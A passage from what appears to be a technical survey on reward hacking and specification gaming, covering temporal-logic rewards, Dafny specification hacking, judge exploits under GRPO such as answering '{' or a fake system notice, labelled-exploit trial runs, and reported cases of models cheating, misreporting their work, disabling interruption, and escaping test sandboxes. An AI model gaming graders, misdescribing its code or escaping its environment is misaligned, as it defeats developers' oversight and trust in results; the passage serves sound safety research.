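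Averaging over rollouts causes a more serious problem. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) warn in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* that a policy can raise its expected robustness through a few excellent rollouts while violating the formula often. Suppose a drone must come within 10 metres of a target. A policy that always stops at 8 metres scores 2, because it is 2 metres inside the limit. A policy that lands on the target 60% of the time and stops at 13 metres otherwise averages $0.6\times10-0.4\times3=4.8$. The learner will choose the second policy, even though it fails in 40% of flights.

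Smoothing can also distort the score. Li, Ma and Belta replace the maximum with a smooth approximation, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_t e^{\beta x_t}$, because their method needs gradients. With $\beta=10$, a rollout that misses the target range by 0.3 at each of 200 steps has a true robustness of −0.3 but a smoothed score of about +0.23, though a larger $\beta$ shrinks the error.

The other main method uses an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress on the task from what happens at each step. The learner receives the automaton's state along with the environment's, so it can act on what has already happened. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, describe the simplest kind, which gives a reward of 1 in states where the rollout satisfies the formula and 0 elsewhere. Because this reward may be rare, they also built a version that records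 running minima and maxima and gives partial credit. It did at least as well as the simple kind in their tests.

### A delivery rule that a robot can satisfy by avoiding requests

Suppose a courier robot has the objective "whenever a request arrives, deliver within 30 minutes":

$$\mathsf{G}(\text{request}\rightarrow\mathsf{F}_{\le 30}\,\text{deliver}).$$

An automaton for this rule is idle when no request is outstanding, starts a clock when a request arrives, and moves to a failed state if the clock passes 30 minutes. The robot receives a reward of 1 at the end of a shift if the automaton never entered the failed state.

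If the robot meets each deadline with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it meets all ten deadlines in a shift of ten requests with probability $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$. But suppose customers can make a request only while the robot is at the front desk. A robot that never goes there receives no requests and satisfies the formula with probability 1, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

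Even if the robot delivers more reliably, it still has an incentive to avoid the desk. With a success rate of 0.99 per request it succeeds in about 90% of shifts, and with 0.999 in about 99%, so avoiding the desk is still more successful unless the robot never misses a deadline. The learner can also find this policy gradually. A robot that skips half the requests succeeds in 77% of shifts, and each further request it avoids raises its chances by about 5%. A weak learner might stop at 60% and seem to be delivering as intended but in need of practice, while a stronger one would keep avoiding requests until nobody could make any.

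Using robustness as the reward leaves the same loophole. The score for "if $a$ then $b$" is $\max\{-\rho(a),\rho(b)\}$, so the robot can get a high reward without achieving $b$ by keeping $\rho(a)$ well below zero.

Researchers met this problem earlier in reactive synthesis, which computes a controller from a formula without learning. A typical formula requires the system to keep its guarantees if the environment meets certain assumptions, so a controller can satisfy the formula by making the environment violate them. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a stricter definition, under which the system must never prevent the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) requires that the environment always be able to meet its recurring assumptions.

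For the courier, the matching rule is that customers can always place an order. LTL can't express this, because a formula describes what happens in one run, not what could have happened. Requiring that requests keep arriving would penalise the robot for a quiet day. Rewarding each on-time delivery would encourage it to generate orders, much as the office-cleaning robot in Li and colleagues' 2016 paper makes a mess to clean it up. The simplest fix may be to change the environment so that orders reach the robot wherever it is.

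### An audit for clauses that did no work

Logicians call a clause vacuous if a run satisfies it without the clause having any effect. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) audits learned policies for vacuous satisfaction. Its main example is FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani added a clause requiring an agent that steps on a certain optional square to visit a reset square later. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves, one that crosses the optional square and then visits the reset square, and one that avoids the optional square.

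The audit checks whether each successful rollout would still satisfy the formula if resetting had been impossible. If it would, the reset clause had no effect on the result. A policy's vacuity score is the share of its successful rollouts for which this is true.

Bacchiani trained policies with 50 random seeds under each of three rewards. Compared with similarly successful policies, those rewarded only for satisfying the whole formula had vacuity scores 0.24 higher on average, while those also rewarded for progress through the formula had scores 0.17 lower. In a taxi task with a similar clause about maintenance, every learned policy avoided triggering the maintenance warning, so the results don't show whether any of them would have responded to one.

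On the frozen lake, both routes were equally good, so avoiding the clause earned nothing extra. The courier gains by avoiding requests, so the effect should be stronger there. Bacchiani also wrote the clauses to test the audit, and nobody planned to deploy them.

Even so, this is the clearest recent example of a deliberate trial run on temporal-logic objectives. Such trials are rare. Most studies from 2025 and 2026, including those by Bozkurt and colleagues and by Adalat and Belardinelli, train on formulas to see whether a method learns faster or succeeds more often. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) similarly reports that, more generally, researchers mostly catalogue cases of specification gaming after a system has found a shortcut.

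### Formula, translation or training

When a policy trained on a formula behaves badly, the designers need to compare its reward with the probability that it satisfies the formula to work out which of three things went wrong.

| What the trial run shows | Likely fault | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Near-maximal reward, formula satisfied, unwanted behaviour | The formula | Watch the rollouts and look for vacuous clauses |
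| Near-maximal reward, formula violated more often than necessary | The translation into reward | Compute the best achievable satisfaction probability |
| Reward well below the maximum | The learner has not converged | Train longer, or add reward for progress |

A designer can easily mistake a training failure for an impossible formula, and might then rewrite a formula that has nothing wrong with it. In another of Bacchiani's tests, an agent on a 9-by-9 grid had to visit coloured squares in order while avoiding walls and bombs. When the agent was rewarded only for satisfying the formula, none of 28 seeds learned a satisfying policy, even in checks of up to 2 million episodes. When it was also rewarded for progress, all 28 did.

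A formula can also be held out of training and used to check agents trained on an ordinary reward. One published gridworld contains a button that disables the agent's interruption mechanism. Agents trained only on the task reward pressed the button in 47 of 50 seeds, and checking them against a formula that forbids pressing it caught all 47 cases.

### A translation that fails on four squares

Errors in translating a formula into rewards are harder to spot, because the formula is correct and the learner has maximized the rewards it was given. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) found such an error in a method that Sadigh and colleagues published in 2014.

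That method used a Rabin automaton, which can accept or reject runs that never end. The automaton has one or more pairs of event sets, $(B_i,G_i)$. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, events in $G_i$ recur forever and events in $B_i$ eventually stop. Sadigh and colleagues picked one pair, rewarded the learner for each event in $G_i$ and penalized it for each event in $B_i$. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the learner would find such a policy given a suitable pair, penalty and discount.

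The counterexample has four cells:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Start | X |
| **Bottom** | Y | Bad |

In each cell the agent can rest or go. Going moves it sideways with probability $p$ and vertically with probability $1-p$. The agent must end up staying in X forever or staying in Y forever, and must never enter the bad cell:

$$(\mathsf{FG}\,X\vee\mathsf{FG}\,Y)\wedge\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{bad}.$$

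The solution is to go once and then rest. The first move always leads to X or Y, so this succeeds with probability 1.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for X and another for Y, and the designer must choose between them before training. Suppose the reward comes from the X pair and the agent lands in Y. Resting there forever counts as failure for that pair, so the agent has nothing to lose by moving on. It returns to the start with probability $1-p$ and enters the bad cell with probability $p$. Its overall chance $x$ of reaching X therefore satisfies

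$$x=p+(1-p)^2x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{2-p}.$$

For the Y pair the same argument gives $1/(1+p)$. When $p$ is one half, both equal 2/3. The learner maximises its reward but still enters the bad cell from a safe one a third of the time. Hahn and colleagues show that no choice of pair or penalty avoids this.

They also found a flaw that arises even with a single pair and nothing to penalise. The reward depends on how often good events happen, but the formula requires only that they keep happening. A policy that guarantees a good event every ten steps always satisfies the formula and averages 0.1 points a step. Another policy either produces a good event at every step or never produces one, each with probability one half. It averages 0.5 points a step, so the reward favours it even though it fails the formula half the time.

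Their repair begins with a different machine, a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. It has only one kind of special event, called an accepting transition, which must recur forever. Resting in X and resting in Y both produce accepting transitions, so nobody has to choose between them. At each accepting transition, the run also stops with probability $1-\zeta$ and pays 1 point. The chance of having been paid after $k$ accepting transitions is

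$$1-\zeta^k.$$

A run with infinitely many accepting transitions is therefore certain to get its point, however far apart the transitions are. A run with only a few will probably get nothing if $\zeta$ is close to 1. Hahn and colleagues prove that when $\zeta$ is above some threshold, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

The choice of $\zeta$ matters a great deal in practice, even when a policy can satisfy the formula with certainty and any $\zeta$ works in theory. Suppose a dead-end path has 20 accepting transitions. With $\zeta=0.5$, the agent receives a reward there with probability 0.999999, which a learner can't tell apart from 1. With $\zeta=0.9999$, the probability is 0.002 and the difference is obvious, but an agent on the right path now passes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it earns anything. Hahn, Perez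 and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, name this delay as the method's drawback because it requires long training episodes. The repair makes the translation correct but slows convergence.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates these objectives into average reward in a way that preserves the best policies. The translation uses a reward with its own memory, and learning is guaranteed to find those policies only in the limit of endless training. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still describes the Rabin condition as difficult, if not impossible, to turn into a reward.

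### Testing translations with Mungojerrie

*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that the same group built for finding such errors. The user supplies a small model of the environment, with all its probabilities, and an objective written as a formula or an automaton. The user then picks a standard learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, and one of several reward schemes, including the faulty one from 2014.

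The learner trains without access to the probabilities. When it finishes, the tool holds the learned policy fixed, works out how the environment behaves under it, and passes the result to a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of satisfying the formula. The model checker can also calculate the highest probability any policy could achieve. If the learner has maximised its reward and the two numbers still differ, the reward scheme is at fault.

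In one example, a gambler starts with 5 units, makes fair bets and wants to reach 7. The gambler may drop to 1 unit at most once. The learned policy succeeds with probability 5/7, which is optimal, and never drops to 1 unit. The allowance for one drop therefore had no effect, much like the reset clause in the frozen lake example.

Mungojerrie can also compare automata, which is useful because some correct translations of a formula are harder to learn from than others. Hahn and colleagues trained a learner for 2,000 episodes on each of two automata equivalent to $\mathsf{FG}\,x\vee\mathsf{GF}\,y$. The environment had two long chains of states, one of which showed many $x$'s before switching permanently to $y$'s. With one automaton the learner reliably found a policy that succeeds with probability 1, but with the other it usually found one that succeeds only half the time, because a long run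 of $x$'s could lead it to commit too early to the wrong half of the formula.

The model checker tests the policy against the user's formula, so it can't find a mistake in that formula. The courier that avoids the front desk would get a perfect result. The checker also needs a complete model with finitely many states, which limits it to simplified versions of most real tasks.

### What finite experience cannot settle

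Some formulas have a further problem that no reward scheme can fix. Littman and colleagues consider an agent that must stay in a good state forever and can choose between two actions, each of which keeps it there with some fixed probability per step. If that probability is exactly 1, the agent succeeds. If it is 0.9999, the agent gets through 1,000 steps about 90% of the time but is certain to fail eventually, so its probability of satisfying "always" is 0. No fixed number of trials can reliably distinguish 1 from every value just below it, yet the best action may depend on the difference.

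Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, identify which formulas have this problem. Their standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires that, in every environment, a limited number of steps is enough to learn a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, with confidence $1-\delta$. They prove that an LTL formula meets this standard if and only if, for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "True for the next 100 steps" therefore meets the standard, but "always" and "eventually" without a time limit do not.

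The proof uses two environments that look alike. In both, the agent waits in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability $p$ at each step, and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. The environments differ only in which action is which. Until the agent leaves the waiting state for the first time, it can only guess. Yang and colleagues show that a learner needs at least

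$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

steps. For 95% confidence, that is about 2,300 steps if $p$ is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if it is one in a million. The designer doesn't know $p$, so no budget is certain to be enough. When they ran existing algorithms on this problem, the number of steps needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

A trial run with no violations of an "always" formula can therefore support a claim about shifts of the length that the designers tested, but not about a robot that runs indefinitely. If requests keep coming forever, a courier robot that meets 99.9999% of its deadlines satisfies the unbounded rule with probability 0, the same as one that never delivers anything. Only a robot that never misses a deadline or one that prevents nearly all requests has a probability above 0, and the second is much easier to build.

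Designers can avoid the problem by setting a time limit or by relying on a known minimum for the environment's probabilities. Littman and colleagues propose a softer version of the logic, geometric LTL, in which each operator expires at a random time. Suppose "always" expires with probability 0.001 at each step, so that it covers about 1,000 steps on average. If the agent leaves the good state with probability $q$ per step, it succeeds with probability

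$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.999\,q}.$$

This is 1 when $q$ is 0 and 0.999 when $q$ is one in a million, so a small error in estimating $q$ now has a small effect. But the objective has changed, and the designers must decide whether 1,000 steps on average is what they need.

### Weak contracts in program verification

Formal objectives are also used to train language models that write software. In Dafny, a programming language built for proofs, each piece of code can have a contract that states what must be true before and after it runs. A verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract for every possible input. Rewarding a successful proof seems ideal because a program can't pass by luck on a few test cases.

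In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 such tasks. The model received a reward of 1 for code that the verifier proved correct and 0.1 for code that compiled but failed verification. Tan blocked obvious forms of cheating, such as changing the contract or making the verifier assume something false. Over 430 training steps, the average reward on 265 unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

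Tan then read some of the answers. One task, about packing cowbells, had a contract that required only a result of at least zero, and the model returned 0. Another, about the area of a farm, included a helper function that computed the required answer, and the model called it. Tan calls this specification hacking. The proofs were all valid, but the contracts did not require a solution to the original problem.

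The unseen tasks gave no warning because they came from the same collection and had the same kinds of weak contract. They tested whether the model's behavior carried over to new tasks, but performance was still scored with the draft reward. Ordinary tests of whether each program solved the original problem would have been a better held-out measure.

Tan inspected only five tasks in detail, so it is unclear how much of the 0.581 came from hacking. Tan used another language model to rate the contracts in a larger collection of 2,334 tasks, and kept the 1,149 whose contracts seemed faithful, not too revealing and not too easy. A new run on these tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell back to 0.097. The lower scores suggest that weak contracts had inflated the first result, but the second run also used harder tasks from different sources and another answer format. A later version, which showed the model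 the verifier's errors and let it try again, raised the share of programs that passed from 9.7% to 31.1%.

A simpler check could have found many of these contracts before training. The verifier can score trivial policies, such as returning 0 or calling each available helper, without any learner. Testing ten fixed answers on each of the 883 tasks would take 8,830 verifier calls, while Tan estimates that the first training run made about 200,000.

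The risk is greater when the model also writes the specification. *SpecRL* (2026) describes training a model to write specifications for existing code. A trivial postcondition such as "ensures true" always passes the verifier, so it can score higher than a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* gives such specifications a reward of zero.

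## Trial runs before a language model's main training

Tan's model learned from a proof checker. Other language models learn from unit tests, or from a second model that compares each answer with a reference solution. In each case, the grader is the draft reward. Because the main training run is expensive, developers have good reason to look for loopholes in the grader first. They can do a separate training run just to produce a list of exploits, or they can measure the grader's mistakes and the starting model's tendencies and calculate which exploit training will reach first.

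### How GRPO rewards an answer

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and the grader gives each one a reward. Where PPO estimates what is usual, GRPO uses the average of the group, so the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

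As in PPO, training then favours the answers with a positive advantage.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and the grader gives 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. If the grader accepts only one, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5 and the others about −0.35 each. If it accepts six, each of the six has an advantage of only 0.54. If it accepts all eight or none, the model learns nothing from the problem. The advantage doesn't depend on why the grader accepted an answer, so an exploit that succeeds where every honest attempt failed gets the largest possible boost.

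### A first run with labelled exploits

In a labelled-exploit run, developers train on the draft reward but change the prompt. They tell the model that they are red-teaming the task, or attacking it to find its weak points. They ask it to look for unintended exploits and, whenever it finds one, to write "CHEAT:" and an explanation before using it. For example, the model might write that it is about to edit the unit tests so that they always pass.

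The developers search the model's answers for the label, check which exploits are real and fix the task. They then continue training to see whether the model finds more exploits. Once it stops finding them, they start the main training run with the normal prompt.

The method is appealing because reinforcement learning would teach the model to exploit these loopholes anyway, and the prompt makes it more likely to do so openly. Searching for one word also takes far less time than reading thousands of rollouts. But the method has barely been tested. Its inventor tried it in only one environment, where it worked, and warned that it might fail elsewhere.

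Asking the model to label its own behavior will probably miss habits that need no explicit reasoning. If a model has to work out what would flatter a particular user, it can label that step. If it flatters people automatically, it may never notice the habit, much as people asked to announce their meaningful hand gestures would miss most of them. The model is even less likely to label habits it had before the run. Flattery is also hard to fix, because developers can't stop the human raters from liking it.

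Under GRPO, two answers that use the same exploit get the same reward and the same advantage even if only one labels it, so nothing in training preserves the labels. Developers can add a bonus when the model labels a real exploit and subtract a small penalty for false alarms, but someone then has to check the labels during training.

Some evidence suggests that models are poor at reporting their own cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks would not admit to cheating when asked. A Chinese-language account, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and adds that reading the models' written reasoning also missed some cases. Those models had broken the rules, however, and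 a model with permission to exploit has less reason to hide it. Developers who use labels should still compare the top-scoring answers, labelled or not, with a held-out measure.

### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict, before training a model, which loophole it would exploit. The model answered maths problems, and a second language model judged the answers. Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", so a model can score well by simply answering "{" every time. They took 14 such patterns from earlier research and recorded how often each of seven judges accepted them across 471 problems.

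But a flaw in the judge matters only if the model produces the answer that exploits it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get a pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded exploits to expect in each training step:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat p$ is how often the starting model produces the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Each step in their runs had 256 answers, eight for each of 32 problems, and one judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems. If the starting model writes "{" in 4% of its answers, the exposure is

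$$256\times0.04\times0.63\approx6.5.$$

If the model writes "{" in only 0.3% of answers, the exposure is about 0.5, so a rewarded exploit appears only about once every two steps, even though the judge is equally flawed in both cases.

The model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Before the reinforcement learning, Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three seeds so that every pattern appeared at each share. They recorded the exposures, then trained the model with reinforcement learning for 300 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong answers that used it and passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points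 at two consecutive checks.

The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and was the most frequent in only two. A developer who looked only at the judge's false-positive rates would therefore have picked the wrong loophole in half of these 12 runs.

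The judge's false-positive rate alone was nearly as informative as exposure about the easier question of which patterns are dangerous at all. On the 24 runs with the four main judges, it separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Overall accuracy was much less useful. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. This judge was built from one that was only 93.3% accurate but accepted "{" on 13% of problems, and the model exploited the original in one of three runs.

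The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six later runs are better evidence, because each had its own starting model. In these, Lyu and colleagues seeded just two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs in which the model produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. They recorded their predictions before training, and all six were right. This is one run from each pair:

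| Pattern | Share of starting answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| Bare claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
| Bare claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
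| Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, it began at about step $281/x^{1.03}$, where $x$ is the exposure. That is around step 41 for an exposure of 6.5 and nearly step 600 for an exposure of 0.5, twice the length of the run. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs, but longer runs might lower that threshold. In the six later runs, exploitation began at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, so a developer shouldn't rely on the formula to predict how long training will stay safe.

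### Hard problems and later takeovers

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4 did not spread.

GRPO scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem, which explains most of this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. At those rates, an accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.8 on a hard problem and 0.7 on an easy one, so a successful exploit counts about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem.

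Failed exploits also count against the pattern. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group, a pattern's average advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

For "{", which has a false-positive rate of 63%, this is about 1.03 on hard problems and −0.02 on easy ones, where the model does just as well by answering honestly. A trial run on easy problems would have made this judge look safe, which is another reason to match the difficulty of the real tasks. But the hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference.

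Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the model had exploited first. The model exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than before. In one of these runs, the researchers wrongly predicted that the model would switch to the fake system notice. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of ordinary answers, so using the notice gained the model almost nothing.

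The first exploit to spread may not be the one that lasts, either. In one run from the table, "{" began to spread rapidly at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, but by step 300 the second had replaced the first. While most answers were honest attempts, the judge accepted about a fifth of them, so either exploit beat the average. Once "{" filled most groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards the 69% rate for "{", and only a pattern that the judge accepted more often could still become more common. The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time. Exposure therefore helps predict which pattern the model will exploit first, while the judge's error rate matters more for which one dominates late in a long run. The second pattern can replace the first only if the model is still producing it by then, and in another run the model had stopped.

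Measuring the starting model's habits took 4,000 sample answers, about 5% of the number in one training run. But the evidence comes from a single small model, a narrow kind of maths problem and patterns that Lyu and colleagues mostly had to plant. Without planted examples, the model exploited nothing within 300 steps. Developers also can't calculate exposure for an exploit that isn't on the list. To find more exploits, they could do a labelled-exploit run with the special prompt, then measure how often the model produces each one under the normal prompt. The special prompt changes $\hat p$, so the order in which exploits appear in the labelled-exploit run is weak evidence of their order in the real one.

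### Trial runs on simulated regulations

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to look for loopholes in rules written for people. Their test set, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 recreate real regulations as they stood before someone closed a known loophole. Another 20 are invented, and the last 20 retell the invented ones in fictional worlds.

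The learner, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, reads the rules and scoring system, then writes a plan. The prompt doesn't ask it to find loopholes. Gemini 3 Flash turns the plan into actions from a hidden list, works out their effects from a fixed description of the environment, and calculates a score. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it to the next prompt. The learner gets no reward for plans that break these added rules and extra reward for beating its previous best score. It trains with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

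On the real regulations, the trained model found 61.25% of the known loopholes, and 90.85% of its strategies matched one of them. Liu and colleagues also gave three methods without training the same number of attempts. These are the shares of known loopholes that each method found:

| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | Fictional versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans from a single prompt | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
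| Repeated prompts with the added rules | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training did better only on the real regulations, whose loopholes the model is also most likely to have read about. One is hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. The untrained model found over half of the known loopholes just by writing many plans.

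Broad plans also raise the 61% figure. One plan in the airline environment matched nine of the ten changes airlines had made to close loopholes, and across all the real regulations the first strategy alone accounted for 44% of known loopholes. Someone testing a new rule should therefore expect a lower figure, and might do as well with a good search without training.

Practice on old rules may help, however. Models trained only on the real regulations found more loopholes in the invented and fictional systems than models trained directly on those systems. The best checkpoint led by more than 15 percentage points on both, but Liu and colleagues chose it after seeing the results. Developers could similarly train a tester on old tasks with known loopholes before giving it a new draft reward.

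The repairs worked less well. When Liu and colleagues extended training on five environments from 10 rounds to 100, the best scores came early but the model kept finding loopholes. Many later plans followed the wording of the added rules but still used the same underlying trick. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but barely reduced the number found. In a labelled-exploit run, the model may therefore never stop finding exploits, especially if the developers ban each example instead of fixing what makes it work.

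The model often refused when Liu and colleagues asked for loopholes outright, but almost never when they asked it to maximise a score. When they asked the trained model to review its own strategies, it identified only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. Most of those it missed involved unclear procedures or interactions between institutions, where nothing in the wording sounded illegal or unethical.

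### Why the trial model should not go into use

A trial run leaves developers with a list of exploits and a model that has practised cheating. They should keep the list but start the main run from the original weights, because cheating can spread beyond the task on which the model learned it. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models fine-tuned on mild reward hacks also chose hacks that required serious harm and evading oversight. These models learned by imitating examples rather than through reinforcement learning, and their awareness of being tested may have affected the result. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study with a similar finding, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

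Explicitly telling the model to exploit the task might limit this spread, since the model would be doing what its developers asked. But once the developers have the list of loopholes, they have little to gain by keeping the weights and hoping the instruction worked.

Developers should also keep the trial's rollouts out of later training data, even high-scoring ones, because many of those may be exploits. Lyu and colleagues cite a finding from *Countdown-Code* that hacking can resurface in reinforcement learning when about 1% of the fine-tuning examples contain it. Their own results suggest that more examples make this more likely. With the four main judges, the model exploited none of the patterns planted at 0.3%, two of 112 at 1.2% and seven of 112 at 4.0%.

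### Testers that rarely cheat

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals. The results come from the reward-hacking benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Gray Swan ran 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks and averaged each model's cheating rate across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA reported rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

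The benchmark's definition of cheating is broader than reward exploitation. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), it includes tampering with the scorer, but also crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using.

A low exploit rate is good in a deployed model but can be a drawback in a model used to test draft rewards. If these rates carried over to a training run with 256 answers per step, Gemini 3.8 Flash would try about 161 exploits in the first step and GPT-6.2 Astra about two. Training Astra on a flawed draft reward might therefore not reveal the flaw for a long time, even if another model would exploit it almost at once. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also found large differences between models, with exploit rates from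 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for one of DeepSeek's R1 models.

Training on tasks with known loopholes doesn't always produce much hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, on which reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the team expected. The team suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily in the team's fine-tuning experiments.

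But a model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks may still be good at finding exploits when asked. In Rajan's tests, the newer Claude model was far better than the older one at writing wrong patches on request. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same ability in BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to search benchmarks for possible reward hacks. Without the prompt used in a labelled-exploit run, a well-behaved model may not be usable as a tester.

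Low cheating rates may also be partly due to the model detecting that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to the prompt of a task designed to tempt agents into cheating, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on one environment. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic figures in which awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A trial run that looks like a test could therefore show less cheating than the main run will.

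The way Fable 5.2 cheated also makes its labels harder to trust. In some rollouts, peralice found that the model described its solution using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. The descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected the grader's alarms were false. Someone checking a labelled-exploit run should read the code as well as the model's description of it.

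Developers can check whether a tester finds loopholes by planting one in the draft reward. Lyu and colleagues did this with a judge that accepted every answer not written in the required box, and their model began to exploit it at step 150. If a tester misses a loophole that easy to find, its failure to find any in the real draft is weak evidence that the draft has none. Developers still need to audit the main run even if the tester is good, as the Avalon-M1 team found.

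Strong testers also need a secure environment, because the exploits they find may lie outside the task. 茄子 describes a run in the UK tests where a faulty set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and it wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, setting off a security alert. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Neither case was a labelled-exploit run, where the prompt would have encouraged the agents to look for shortcuts.

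## Avalon-M1, where the main training run became the test

General Reasoning, the company behind *Avalon-M1*, audited its environments before training, then found many more faults in them during the main training run. The model has 120 billion parameters and works as an organisation, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others, and all share one reward. The company trained it for 200 steps on 147 environments, with tasks such as rebuilding well-known software in another programming language. Some environments were added after training started, so no earlier audit could have covered them. During the run, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories (the folders that hold each environment's code).

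### How the team searched the rollouts

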